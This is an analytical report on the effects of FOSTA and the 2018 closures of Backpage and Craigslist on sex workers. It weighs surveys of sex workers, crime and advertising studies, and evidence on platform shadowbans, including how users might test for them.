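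The survey also found that 68% of respondents used at least two shared lists of dangerous clients before FOSTA. Right after it, 39% did, and by 2022 the figure had risen only to 43%. Separately, 43% of respondents had become less likely to help newcomers who asked for safety advice. Some feared that the newcomer was an undercover officer, and others feared that the police might treat them as pimps for helping.

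Thirty-nine percent of respondents reported more violence from clients, including clients who secretly removed a condom. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office appears to cite this figure in support of a bill that would require the federal health department to study FOSTA's effects on sex workers. COYOTE did not publish the share who experienced less violence, so readers can't tell from this figure how violence changed overall.

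Of the roughly 56 respondents who had experienced force, fraud or coercion in the sex trade, 64% said force and coercion had increased since FOSTA, and 67% said violence from clients had increased. These shares are much higher than in the whole sample, and FOSTA was supposed to protect these people. But the comparison is partly circular, because someone whom a pimp first coerced in 2019 is in this group as a result of that experience and will naturally report that coercion has increased. People still under a trafficker's control are also unlikely to answer a survey sent to escorts.

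The largest of these surveys is *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (2024), by Majic, Ditmore and Li. They wrote the questionnaire with sex workers' organisations around the US, which shared the link through their networks in early 2023. Each eligible respondent received $20, which attracted fraudulent responses. The researchers kept 211 of the 2,850 first-round responses after checking for duplicates, foreign locations, suspicious internet addresses and contradictory answers. For the second round, they checked people first and sent each a personal link, which added 229 responses. They acknowledge that they may have excluded some real sex workers and kept some impostors.

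Of the 440, 78.2% had lost access to at least one platform, most often on social media. Among the 269 who described how their income changed afterwards, about 84% said it fell. (The article's text gives 88.4%, which doesn't match its table.) Nearly a third of those who answered a follow-up question said their income had never recovered. Of the 52 people who had lost an account with a payment company and answered a question about their balance, 36 said the company had kept it. Only 14 of those 36 had got their money back.

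Majic and colleagues found no significant difference in who lost accounts, and none by race or gender in who lost income, although they had expected deplatforming to harm disabled workers, people of colour, and trans and nonbinary people most. Disabled workers were less likely to lose income (68.5%, against 87.7% of workers without a disability), perhaps because many already earned little. But in COYOTE's survey, disabled respondents lost income slightly more often than average.

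Majic and colleagues did find differences between groups in how safe people felt. After losing an account, 57.5% of people felt anxious about what they did online, felt watched, or felt less safe. The share was 78% among nonbinary people, trans men and other small gender groups, and 57% among women who weren't trans. It was 74% among people of colour who weren't Black, 55% among white respondents and 49% among Black respondents. This measure of safety is broad because it includes worries about surveillance, and only 23.3% chose "felt less safe" itself.

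Of those who lost accounts, about half complained to the platform, 45% opened a new account and 42% moved to another platform. Of the 302 who knew about FOSTA and described their response to it, 42% had tightened their privacy and 37% had tried alternative platforms. About a third had stopped taking part in some online forums, which may have protected them from the police but cut them off from colleagues' warnings.

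### Outside the US

Craigslist and Backpage also carried advertisements in other countries, so sex workers abroad lost them too. *FOSTA* (Jones, 2022) describes interviews with 34 escorts in eight countries, all trans men or nonbinary. Twelve worked outside the US, but the account of FOSTA's effects abroad rests mainly on two of them. Luke, in Canada, said Backpage and Craigslist's personals had disappeared there as well. Coen, in Australia, had lost many clients after ceasing to work as a woman, and said bookings dropped again as soon as Backpage closed. The subtitle's phrase "transnational disaster" is a strong conclusion to draw from two interviews, though Jones also cites earlier research and reporting from Australia and New Zealand.

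The interviews are more useful for explaining why free sites mattered. In 2019 one of the largest paid sites charged $240 a month for a basic advertisement in New York, and many paid sites had no category for trans men or nonbinary people. Escorts who couldn't pay, or whom these sites excluded, had few places to advertise after losing Craigslist and Backpage. Jones concludes that FOSTA did the most harm to the most marginalised workers. The interviews can't establish that because they included only trans men and nonbinary people, and the larger survey found no significant difference in income loss by gender or race.

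### From a lost site to a dangerous client

Respondents in all these studies describe roughly the same path from a closed website to physical danger, starting with fewer enquiries. London, a nonbinary escort in the US, told Jones that three regular clients from Craigslist and Backpage had stayed on after the sites closed. London couldn't find new clients and over time lost those three as well.

A worker who gets fewer enquiries can turn down fewer clients. Suppose an escort needs four bookings a week to pay her bills and gets ten enquiries. She can turn down the six men who worry her most, but only one if enquiries fall to five.

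Her screening then gets weaker, partly because clients know she needs the work. Clients may also resist screening out of fear. Mason, another of Jones's interviewees, said new clients became much warier of it right after FOSTA, apparently because they suspected he was a police officer. Some escorts also stopped discussing services in writing, so disagreements they could once have settled by email may now come up when they are alone with the client.

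Some workers turn to a manager or to the street. One of COYOTE's respondents described a woman who was working away from home when the sites closed and joined an agency because she could no longer advertise. The agency sent her to a man who beat and robbed her, and the police said they could arrest him only if they arrested her too. The story is second-hand and nobody can check it, but it shows how losing the choice of clients can put a worker in danger.

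Street work usually pays less and is more dangerous than indoor work. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah 2026) cites an English survey in which 44% of outdoor workers had experienced violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers. US studies in the same review found that street workers earn about $500 a week from seven clients, while indoor workers earn about $4,000 from four. An escort who moves to the street therefore probably won't earn as much as she did before, though these averages also reflect differences between the two groups of workers.

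None of the surveys followed individual workers along this path, but McBride, Shannon and colleagues (2022) tested one part of it in *Seeing pre-screened, regular clients associated with lower odds of workplace sexual violence*. They used interviews with 925 women in Vancouver, scheduled every six months between 2010 and 2019. When more than three-quarters of a woman's clients were repeat clients, the odds that a client would force her into sex without a condom were 30% lower. The odds of sexual violence were 27% lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among women who worked outdoors or in places such as hotels and clients' homes.

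These results support the idea that losing regular clients is dangerous. They are weaker evidence about screening, because McBride and colleagues counted repeat clients and did not measure whether anyone had checked them beforehand. Clients' earlier behavior may also explain part of the effect, since a woman is more likely to see a man again if he behaved well the first time.

### How far to trust the answers

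Researchers can't draw a random sample of US sex workers because no list of them exists. Shah thinks one million is probably the best available estimate of their number, or about 0.8% of women. At that rate, a random survey would need about 55,000 women to find 440 sex workers, even if every sex worker told the truth. Many wouldn't, because admitting to the work can expose them to arrest, eviction or the loss of their children. A household survey would also miss people without a home, and about 11% of Majic's respondents had no fixed address.

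The Vancouver researchers used time-location sampling, which means they went to the places where sex workers find clients, including streets, massage parlours and websites, at different times of day and recruited people there. This is slower and more expensive than posting a link, but it reaches people who don't follow activists. They also asked about the past six months at each interview, which made the answers less dependent on memory.

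The American surveys relied on activist networks, and the people who answered may have been those with the most to complain about. Respondents could also guess how campaigners would use the results. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which sued to overturn FOSTA, paid for the survey by Majic and colleagues and says the research informs its opposition to the law. But online surveys miss people who lost internet access or left sex work, and some of them may have suffered the most.

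Respondents may also blame FOSTA for too much. Blunt and Wolf noticed this in their results, where many people mistakenly thought the law had closed Backpage. Some of their respondents also described losing PayPal accounts in 2015 or earlier, before the law passed. COYOTE made the problem worse by asking respondents directly what FOSTA had caused. When Machat et al. (2019) asked 299 sex workers in Vancouver about their working conditions after Canada made buying sex a crime in 2014, 72.2% reported no change. The two laws are too different to compare directly, but a restriction that alarms campaigners may not change most sex workers' conditions much.

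None of the three surveys had a comparison group, such as similar workers in a country where the same sites stayed open. By 2022 the pandemic had also disrupted in-person sex work, which could account for some of the lost income in the later surveys. Blunt and Wolf collected their answers for *Erased* before the pandemic began, so the pandemic can't explain the losses reported there. That makes *Erased* the most useful of the three on income, despite its small sample.

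The surveys also found similar losses of safety tools, although their headline figures differ. In COYOTE's survey, 78% said FOSTA had stopped them from using screening that made them feel safe, whereas 22.5% of those who answered a similar question from Majic and colleagues had lost screening tools. But COYOTE asked about particular tools as well as a feeling of safety. The share of its respondents who used no shared list of dangerous clients rose from 20% to 39% right after FOSTA. That net loss of about a fifth is close to the 22.5% and to the 21% in *Erased* who had lost online safety tools.

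The two surveys also found similar rates of street work. Eleven percent of COYOTE's respondents turned to it after FOSTA, and 11.9% of those who told Majic and colleagues how they responded to the law had started or returned to it. The surveys drew on overlapping networks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. Still, it suggests that most online workers who lost income did not turn to street work. It is much less certain whether violence increased, and police records may be a better guide to that than respondents' memories.

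## What do crime and advertising data show?

The closures of Craigslist's personals and Backpage in 2018 mostly moved sex advertisements to other websites, many of them abroad. Crime data show no clear change afterwards in violence against women or sex trafficking, but they are too imprecise to rule out a large change in either. Some of the best evidence that online advertising protects women comes from the period when Craigslist was expanding, but there are serious objections to it.

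### When Craigslist arrived

Between 2002 and 2010, Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different American cities at different times. This let economists use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that got something new with the change in a similar place that didn't. Suppose two cities each have 20 female homicides a year, and Craigslist opens the section in only one of them. Two years later, that city has 15 and the other has 18. Homicides in the first city would probably have fallen by 2 anyway, as they did in the second, so the estimated effect of Craigslist is a fall of 3. The method works only if both cities would have followed the same trend without the section. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the trends matched before the section opened.

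Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, concluded that the section probably reduced female homicides by 12% to 18% and reported rapes of women by 7% to 9%. The homicide estimate changed before publication. The abstract of a 2017 draft, which Econlib (2018) reprinted, put the reduction at 17.4%, and opponents of FOSTA used that draft in the debate over the bill. By February 2019 a later draft said "as much as 10-17 percent", according to Techdirt's *New Study Says The Removal Of Craigslist Erotic Services Pages May Be Linked To An Increase In Murdered Females*. The published estimates come from the section's gradual opening, not from the removal mentioned in that headline.

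The journal version also includes checks for a known flaw in the method. When cities get a service at different times, the standard calculation compares cities that are just getting it with some that already have it. This comparison is misleading if homicides in the earlier cities are still changing because of the service. One check, matrix completion, avoids this by using data from places and periods without the service to estimate what would have happened in each city without it.

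An effect of this size is still surprising, because most women who are killed are not sex workers. If sex workers are about 0.8% of women, as Shah's estimate implies, they would have to be about 17 times as likely as other women to be killed to make up 12% of female victims, and Craigslist would have had to prevent all of those deaths. If it prevented half of the killings of sex workers, they would have to be about 39 times as likely to be killed. Neither figure is impossible, since the 2017 draft cites earlier research in which prostitution had by far the highest homicide rate of any mainly female occupation. But many of the women in most danger worked on the street and may never have used Craigslist, so the true effect was probably smaller, unless the Craigslist section also protected other women.

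Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the section moved more meetings indoors, improved screening and matched workers with more suitable clients. These are hypotheses, but they fit what sex workers say about the internet.

Craigslist also seems to have enlarged the market. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, the main study of the 2018 closures, by Zeng, Smith and Danaher, cites earlier work by Chan, Mojumder and Ghose in which the site's arrival increased prostitution cases by 17.6%. When Rhode Island decriminalised indoor prostitution, the market also grew, while reported rapes fell by 30% and gonorrhoea among women by 40%. A website can therefore make each meeting safer and still increase the number of meetings, some of them with trafficking victims. Zeng and colleagues also cite a study of 150 countries in which those with legal prostitution had more trafficking, although they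 may also differ in how well they detect it.

### Objections to the Craigslist study

Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat criticised the drafts in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, a 2019 article in the journal Dignity in which they also defended FOSTA. Feifer co-founded World Without Exploitation, which campaigns against trafficking and sexual exploitation, but several of the article's objections are good.

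The study's main limitation is that it counts killings of all women, so it can't show whether fewer sex workers died. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem because the FBI data they used don't identify which homicides or rapes relate to prostitution. Researchers have to infer any effect on sex workers from a much larger total, and other changes in violence against women can hide that effect or look like it.

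Feifer and colleagues also argue that the study doesn't connect falling homicides to online advertising. The staggered openings partly address this objection, since a national trend would have affected cities with and without the section. But Craigslist chose where to expand, and if it tended to choose cities where violence was about to fall, the estimate would be too large.

The critics' complaint that the explanations are speculative is fair, and the journal version calls them hypotheses. The critics also object to treating safety as the absence of murder. The published results also cover rape, but only reported rapes, and a sex worker who fears arrest may not go to the police.

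The last objection matters most for judging FOSTA. Feifer and colleagues say that results from the early 2000s don't predict what would happen in 2018, because people's use of the internet had changed. In 2003, Craigslist may have been the first practical way for a woman working on the street to meet clients indoors, whereas an escort who lost Backpage in 2018 could look for another website.

Tjaden and Makin (2024), in *Negotiated Safety?*, looked for a similar effect from Backpage. They compared measures of interest in the site with female homicide rates in 120 single-city areas between 2004 and 2018, and found that greater interest was associated with lower rates. This is weak support for the Craigslist result, because interest in a website isn't the same as use of it by sex workers, and cities with more interest in Backpage may have become safer for other reasons.

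### Where the advertisements went in 2018

The closures affected every US city at once, which left no unaffected cities for comparison. In a 2022 study in Management Science, Zeng and colleagues instead compared 153 cities of at least 100,000 people by the monthly number of sex advertisements per 100,000 residents on Backpage and Craigslist before the closures. The average was 5,359, but the figure ranged from 431 to 37,274 and was high in tourist and convention destinations such as Myrtle Beach. If the closures affected crime, crime should have changed most in the cities that lost the most advertisements relative to their population.

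The first test of the method used advertisements from 14 sites. In April 2018, other sites gained only about 8 advertisements for every 100 that the closures had removed. By October, the seventh month, that figure had risen to about 73, and the average over the whole period was about 40. The market recovered, but slowly enough that a worker without savings could get into serious trouble.

Over 75% of the increase went to sites outside the US. Some had always been foreign, and others left the US around the time of the closures. Doublelist moved its registration from the US to Paris in March 2018, and Tryst moved to the UK in August. Buyers and sellers had little difficulty finding the alternatives. Google searches for terms such as "Backpage alternative site" jumped in late April, and nearly all the remaining sites in the study appeared in the top 20 results.

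The replacement figure counts advertisements, not people. An escort who used to post once on Backpage might have posted on three smaller sites to reach the same number of clients. If many did this, far fewer than 73% of the displaced advertisers had returned by October. The figure also leaves out anyone who found clients through social media.

Other online markets have recovered in the same way. Zeng and colleagues cite studies showing that when police acted against one or two large drug markets, such as Silk Road, buyers and sellers moved to the remaining ones. Blocking many film piracy sites at once has worked better, because some users switched to paying for films legally. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest that internet providers block sex advertising sites, including foreign ones, though they admit that nobody knows whether this would reduce trafficking. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence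 that FOSTA Benefited No One*, replies that blocking would also scatter the advertisements. The comparison with piracy is doubtful too, because most American escorts have no legal place to advertise, whereas film viewers can switch to a legal service.

### How much a finding of "no effect" excludes

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant change in female homicides, rapes, prostitution arrests or trafficking cases in the nine months after the closures. They call these results "precisely estimated" and conclude that the closures had no causal effect on any of them. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion for homicide or trafficking.

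The estimates look more precise than they are because each one gives the effect of losing a single advertisement. For homicide, the working paper's estimate is −0.00000084. The average city lost 5,359 advertisements, which implies a fall of 0.0045 homicides a month per 100,000 residents, or about 1.6% of the average rate of 0.29. On the same scale, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is about 11% of the average rate. The 95% range extends roughly two standard errors on each side of the estimate, from a fall of 23% to a rise of 20%.

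| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |

Zeng and colleagues published the estimates but not the ranges, which are approximate calculations from the standard errors in their working paper. Their slightly different method of computing percentages would give ranges of −19% to +26% for homicide and −26% to +41% for trafficking, which are about as wide.

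If Craigslist's section reduced female homicides by 12% to 18%, completely undoing that effect would increase them by about 14% to 22%. The data are compatible with most of that range, but also with a substantial fall in homicides. The estimate also changes from −1.6% to +8.6% when cities of 50,000 to 100,000 people are included.

The result for rape is more informative. Undoing the whole effect that Cunningham and colleagues found would increase reported rapes by about 8% to 10%, which is at or beyond the top of the range. The closures therefore probably didn't undo all of it, which is unsurprising because most of the advertisements had moved to other sites within seven months.

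The two studies can both be right, although Goldman thinks they implicitly conflict. Craigslist brought many sex workers online for the first time, while the 2018 closures moved workers who were already online to other sites.

### Did trafficking fall?

The trafficking figures also include only cases that somebody noticed. Zeng and colleagues took them from a database that combines police records, news stories and reports from charities. In October 2017, an FBI operation pushed the number of recorded cases so far above normal that the researchers dropped the month from their analysis. That spike isn't evidence that trafficking itself increased.

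Between 2010 and 2014, about three-quarters of the public reports of suspected child sex trafficking that NCMEC received came from Backpage advertisements. After the site's seizure, reports could have fallen simply because people no longer knew where to look. Reports could also have stayed flat while trafficking rose and detection fell, or the reverse.

If FOSTA made it harder to sell minors, fewer would be for sale and buyers would pay more. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, tested this with prices from Erotic Monkey, a site where buyers review escorts. The site doesn't let reviewers list anyone as under 18, so the researchers assumed that minors mostly appear in the youngest category, 18 to 24. They used an algorithm to estimate each person's year of birth from the ages different reviewers had reported over several years. After FOSTA passed,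 hourly prices for the youngest group rose 7% to 17% compared with those for older escorts.

This may mean that traffickers sold fewer minors. Two of the surviving advertising sites, Slixa and AdultSearch, tightened their published rules on trafficking and minors within two months of the law, which makes that explanation more plausible. But the 7% to 17% increase is relative to older escorts' prices, and many of COYOTE's respondents had cut their rates. If older escorts cut their rates by more than younger ones did, the youngest group's relative price would rise even if the number of minors stayed the same.

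The mix of escorts reviewed on Erotic Monkey may also have changed, because a larger review site blocked American visitors in April 2018 and many of its users probably switched to Erotic Monkey. Only about 400 of the 4,730 reviews in the main analysis concerned the youngest group, and nobody could verify that any of those people were under 18. A UC Davis publication list (2024) still included the study as a working paper. The study is a reason to doubt Goldman's claim that there is no evidence FOSTA benefited anyone, but it doesn't establish that trafficking fell.

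Prosecutors rarely used FOSTA. From 2014 to 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran sites for in-person commercial sex, according to GAO. Only one, in June 2020, included a charge under the new crime FOSTA created. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that they had succeeded with older statutes, mainly on racketeering and money laundering. By March 2021 no court had ordered a defendant to compensate victims under that part of FOSTA. One person had sued for damages under it, and a court had dismissed the case. Victims have had little more success using FOSTA's exception to Section 230.

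A law can deter people without many prosecutions, and the departures of 2018 suggest that FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage frightened website owners. Many responded by moving their servers, hosting and domain names to countries where prostitution is legal, mostly in Europe. Their sites remained available to American buyers, but American investigators found it harder to get tips and evidence from them. Complicated payment systems and the growing use of social media also made investigations harder.

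Traffickers also moved to other platforms. GAO found that after April 2018, fewer new federal trafficking cases involved defendants who had found buyers on Backpage, and more involved other platforms. These cases probably understate the problem for the police, since they include only traffickers who were caught.

### Sex-work listings on Google Maps

In late 2026 the journalist Vanessa Grigoriadis searched Google Maps for a massage for her 84-year-old mother and found what looked like advertisements for sex. Writing in Vanity Fair, she asked whether Google Maps is "the new Craigslist". One listing offered a massage with a "happy ending" and directed customers to the messaging app Telegram. Others gave locations where the business was unlikely to be. In *Don't like sex work ads on Google Maps?* (Reason, 2026), Elizabeth Nolan Brown blames the authorities for closing the places where sex workers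 used to advertise.

Brown may be right, since Google Maps is free, as Backpage was, which would suit workers who can't afford the paid sites. But the listings appeared, or at least attracted attention, more than eight years after the closures. Drug dealers have also advertised on Maps, using fake shops that Google removed after reporters in Brussels showed that the shops led buyers to Telegram and WhatsApp channels selling cocaine and other drugs, according to The Brussels Times' *Google pulls illegal drug ads from Maps following Brussels investigation* (2026). FOSTA didn't displace those dealers, so weak checks on new listings could explain both cases.

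Counts of suspicious massage listings before and after April 2018 would help to separate these explanations. If displacement is the cause, listings should have increased soon after the closures, most of all in cities that had relied heavily on Backpage. A few striking examples from one journalist's search can't show whether this happened.

Brown also warns against asking Google to remove the listings on suspicion. Purple lighting over a massage table and massages given in a negligee are both legal, but Google would have to guess from such details. Brown expects Asian and transgender women to suffer most from wrong guesses, because people already tend to assume that they are sex workers or trafficking victims. If Google removed the listings, workers would again have to look for somewhere else to advertise.

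### How workers' reports fit the city totals

The city data are consistent with sex workers' reports of losing income and feeling less safe. Suppose sex workers make up 5% of female homicide victims, a figure invented for illustration. If killings of sex workers rose by half, total female homicides would rise by only 2.5%. For the total to rise by 20%, the top of the range in the homicide data, killings of sex workers would have to increase fivefold.

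Much of what the surveys describe wouldn't appear in police data. If a worker can't safely report a client who secretly removes a condom or refuses to pay, the incident is unlikely to appear in the city's crime figures. Zeng and colleagues point out that under-reporting doesn't distort their rape estimate as long as it stays constant or is unrelated to how heavily a city used the closed sites. But if the closures moved workers in the worst-affected cities to the street and made them more afraid of arrest, those workers might have reported fewer rapes while experiencing more.

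The advertising data support part of the workers' account. When only 8 advertisements had reappeared for every 100 lost, many workers had presumably lost enquiries, at least for a while. Even after most of the advertisements came back, the new market could have been worse for workers. Backpage had brought buyers together on one free site, whereas its successors split them across several sites and often charged for advertisements. An escort might have to pay for several advertisements to get the enquiries she once got for free, and those extra advertisements would appear in the data as a recovery.

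Lost income is therefore the best-supported harm, since both the surveys and the advertising figures suggest it. For violence, the surveys are too unreliable and the city totals too imprecise to show how much it changed, or whether it increased for sex workers as a whole.

It is also unclear how much of any harm FOSTA caused. The government seized Backpage five days before the law was signed, and GAO concluded that nobody could trace the changes in the market to one or the other. Zeng and colleagues estimate the combined effect of losing Backpage and Craigslist's personals. Prosecutors relied on older laws against Backpage, so repealing FOSTA wouldn't bring it back, and a new site like it would still be subject to those laws.

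The federal study that Senator Warren wants would cover trafficking victims as well as sex workers, and researchers could ask both groups directly about violence that the police never hear about. The study would still need reliable data on their lives before April 2018, which the government didn't collect at the time.

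## How do shadowbans work, and how can anyone prove one?

Platforms reduce the reach of some accounts without telling their owners, and several now describe the practice in their rules under other names. A user can confirm some kinds of shadowban by looking herself up from a second account. She usually can't prove that a platform has ranked her posts lower, because views fall for many reasons and only the platform has the full records.

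Sex workers depend heavily on this kind of visibility. In *Erased*, 94% of the online workers advertised on social media and other public platforms. A worker whose account disappears knows what happened, as most respondents to the later 440-person survey did. If she keeps her account but gets half as many enquiries as before, she can't tell whether the cause is the platform, the economy or her latest photographs.

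### What a platform can hide

Removal from search is the easiest form to notice. Normally, typing the first few letters of a username brings up the account. Under a "search suggestion ban", the account appears only when someone types the full name, and sometimes not even then, so a client who half remembers an escort's name won't find her by searching. Platforms can also keep an account's posts out of search results and hashtag pages.

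A platform can also stop recommending an account to strangers. Most views on TikTok come from its For You feed, which shows people videos from creators they don't follow. A video excluded from that feed stays on the creator's profile, but few new people will see it.

Lower ranking is harder to detect. A feed typically scores each post by how likely the viewer is to react to it, and shows the posts with the highest scores. To demote a post, the platform can multiply its score by, for example, 0.8. If 500 posts are competing for 50 places, that may move a post from 40th to 100th, where the viewer never sees it. A small penalty can therefore cause a large fall in views, while the keenest followers still see every post and notice nothing wrong.

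Finally, a platform can hide someone's replies. Reddit goes furthest, since it can filter out everything a user writes while everything still looks normal to that user.

*Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) treats reduced recommendation as a form of content moderation, and notes that YouTube and Facebook call their versions "borderline content" policies. Instagram's term is "non-recommendable". TikTok's community guidelines describe some videos as ineligible for the For You feed. From January 2020, Twitter's terms said it might "limit distribution or visibility" of content. Screenshots leaked after a hack that July showed accounts tagged internally with "Trends Blacklist" and "Search Blacklist".

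Companies have often denied shadowbanning, though some of the denials were narrower than they sounded. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, told Congress in 2018 that the company did not shadowban anyone "based on political ideology", which left open whether it shadowbanned people for nudity. A TikTok spokesperson denied the practice outright in 2020, saying, "This isn't something that we do."

Instagram has changed what it says about shadowbanning more than once, partly because of pole dancers. Carolina Are, a platform researcher at Northumbria University, published a 2022 study of pole dancing and nudity on Instagram, using her own experience as data. One person's experience can't show how common a restriction is, but Instagram confirmed part of the complaint. It apologised to pole dancers and admitted suppressing some hashtags and content, according to *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and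 colleagues, 2025), which Are co-wrote. Instagram's head later said that shadowbanning was "not a thing". Since December 2022, users have been able to use Account Status to see whether Instagram considers them non-recommendable, and to appeal. Kojah and colleagues think this made the practice less secret but otherwise mainly renamed it.

### Posting Into the Void

The main survey on sex workers and shadowbans is *Posting Into the Void* (2020), by Blunt, Coombes and colleagues of Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers, trafficking survivors and allies. They asked about respondents' online experiences during the Black Lives Matter protests between late May and early July 2020, and about shadowbans and lost accounts in general. They shared the questionnaire through Twitter, Instagram and personal contacts. Of the 262 respondents, 55 were sex workers, 85 were activists, 102 were both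 and 20 were neither.

Among those who answered the question, 36 of 48 sex workers (75%) thought a platform had shadowbanned them at some point. So did 60 of the 90 people who were both sex workers and activists (67%), and 15 of the 43 activists who did no sex work (35%).

The report's summary gives very different figures: 31% of sex workers, 13% of activists and 51% of people who were both. These appear to be each group's share of all 117 people who answered yes. The last figure is highest because that group was the largest. Blunt and colleagues conclude that doing both sex work and activism compounds the harm, but the answers to this question don't support that.

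Among respondents who were both sex workers and activists, 49% had received a warning that a platform might delete their account, significantly more than in either of the other groups. In the same group, 82.5% had held back a post for fear of a penalty or legal trouble, compared with 69% of those who were only sex workers and 44% of those who were only activists.

The survey's more specific questions are better evidence than the general one, because respondents could check the answers. Among people who had done sex work, 59% had found that their username didn't appear in searches, compared with 22% of the others. About 7% of sex workers who had an account closed by a platform got it back, compared with 45% of activists, though the second figure seems to represent only five people out of 11.

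Shadowbans can also help impostors. A third of the sex workers whose photos someone had used for a fake account said their own account was hidden at the time, so the fake one came up first.

None of this shows how common shadowbans are. The survey probably attracted people who already suspected one, and nobody checked their suspicions. Sex workers may also post more nudity, so ordinary enforcement of nudity rules could explain part of the gap. But 68% of sex workers, compared with 42% of other respondents, said a platform had marked their posts as sensitive when the posts broke no such rule. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2025), which surveyed 627 British TikTok users, also found that marginalised users often felt TikTok censored posts that were within its rules.

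### Why a fall in views proves little

In November 2026 the journalist Jo Elvin noticed that her Instagram Stories, which used to get at least 10,000 views, were getting about 800. She wondered whether she had become boring, then asked Meta's AI help tool, which told her that Instagram had restricted her account over a Story from July 30 that "promoted drug use". Elvin (2026) writes in *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth* that all she could find from that day was a couple of pictures from the set of a show.

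Elvin would have been right to suspect a restriction, but many people who suspect one are wrong. Reddit has a forum where a bot tells users whether they are shadowbanned, a rare chance to check. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) counted 94,173 requests over about ten years, and only 3.4% came from shadowbanned users. When the researchers asked 500 people for their reasons, the most common was that a post had received less attention than expected. Some had mistaken technical faults for a shadowban.

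Some of the 96.6% who were wrong have a real grievance, since Reddit can secretly remove individual posts without shadowbanning the account. The forum's users also weren't a sample of sex workers, which matters because the likelihood that a fall in views signals a restriction depends on how common restrictions are in the group. For example, views might halve in a given month for 90% of restricted accounts and 20% of unrestricted ones. If the platform restricts 5% of accounts, someone whose views have halved has a 19% chance of being restricted. If it restricts half of all sex workers' accounts, a sex worker who sees the same fall has an 82% chance. Nobody outside the platform knows what share of sex workers it restricts.

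Larger datasets don't automatically solve this. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026 to test whether TikTok suppressed one side of disputes such as the one over Israel and Palestine. When they treated every hourly reading as separate evidence, they found a gap that had a probability below 1 in 10<sup>140</sup> of appearing by chance. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hourly readings.

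The first calculation was wrong because a video's views at 3 p.m. are nearly the same as its views at 2 p.m. Counting each hour as a separate observation made the sample seem much larger than it was. To demonstrate the error, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned accounts to sides at random, so any difference between the sides would be due to chance. The hourly method still falsely detected a difference 95% of the time, while the account method did so about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

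The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to suppression. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and posted mostly in Arabic. Comparing escorts with, say, fitness instructors would have similar problems, since their audiences differ and some followers may not want to "like" an escort's post under their own names.

But the study rules out only a large difference in reach. Within its margin of error, accounts on one side could still outperform those on the other in almost three out of four comparisons. It also tested political opinions, on which TikTok has good reason to appear neutral, whereas platforms openly restrict sexual content.

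### How users investigate, and a better test

Most users rely on comparisons. In a US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, 44% of people who thought they were shadowbanned had noticed a drop in engagement, and 42% had looked for their posts from another account. *Shadowbanning*, a University of Michigan study by Daniel Delmonaco, Oliver Haimson and others, draws on a survey and interviews with marginalised users of several platforms. It describes how these users often test each other's suspicions and report back, in what it calls "collaborative algorithm investigation". This works fairly well for search, where an account either appears or doesn't, but badly for feeds, because a friend's feed depends on what that friend usually watches.

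Outsiders can't see most of the figures either. The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024) charted views of Reels, Instagram's short videos, because those counts are public, whereas only an account's owner can see engagement with its Stories. But most of the users the journalists interviewed didn't regularly post Reels.

An escort could get stronger evidence with a search test. She would choose ten accounts that match hers in size, age, language and frequency of posting but have nothing to do with sex work. For two weeks, several people who follow none of the eleven accounts would search for the first five letters of each username at fixed times and save screenshots of the results. If the ten appeared almost every time and hers never did, bad luck or dull posts would be unlikely to explain the difference.

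A sex worker who wants to find out whether a particular word reduces her reach could write 20 similar posts and randomly choose ten to include it. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten posts out of 20, so if the word had no effect, the probability that the ten posts with it would be the ten least viewed is 1 in 184,756.

Both tests have weaknesses. The second can't detect a penalty on the whole account, which would affect all 20 posts. A post with the word might also trigger a penalty that carries over to the next post without it. Followers may themselves react differently to posts with the word. The escort could also lose her account over the ten risky posts. The search test avoids most of these problems but can't measure ranking in feeds.

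Neither test reveals intent. In 2018 Twitter briefly stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans in its search bar, and in 2020 TikTok sharply reduced how often it showed Black Lives Matter activists' videos. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, both companies blamed technical faults. Outsiders can't tell a fault from a policy, and a fault harms the user just as much. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that only the platform's own logs could show whether it demoted the content or viewers lost interest.

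### The case for secrecy

Platforms have a good reason to hide some restrictions. A spammer who learns that he has been banned can open a new account within minutes, but one who has been shadowbanned may keep writing posts that nobody else sees. The term seems to date from 2001, when moderators of Something Awful quietly limited the reach of people who joined its forums to harass others. Hidden restrictions also benefit sex workers, because a stalker who doesn't know that his messages have stopped arriving has less reason to find another way to send them.

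Secrecy works best against people who don't check whether they've been shadowbanned, though, and a professional spammer will check. He can search for his account from a second one, or ask the bot on Reddit. An escort who has spent years building one account under her working name is less likely to check and has much more to lose. Secrecy also leads other users to suspect they've been shadowbanned. On Reddit there were 28 mistaken suspicions for every correct one, and a platform that denies everything gives people no way to learn that they are wrong.

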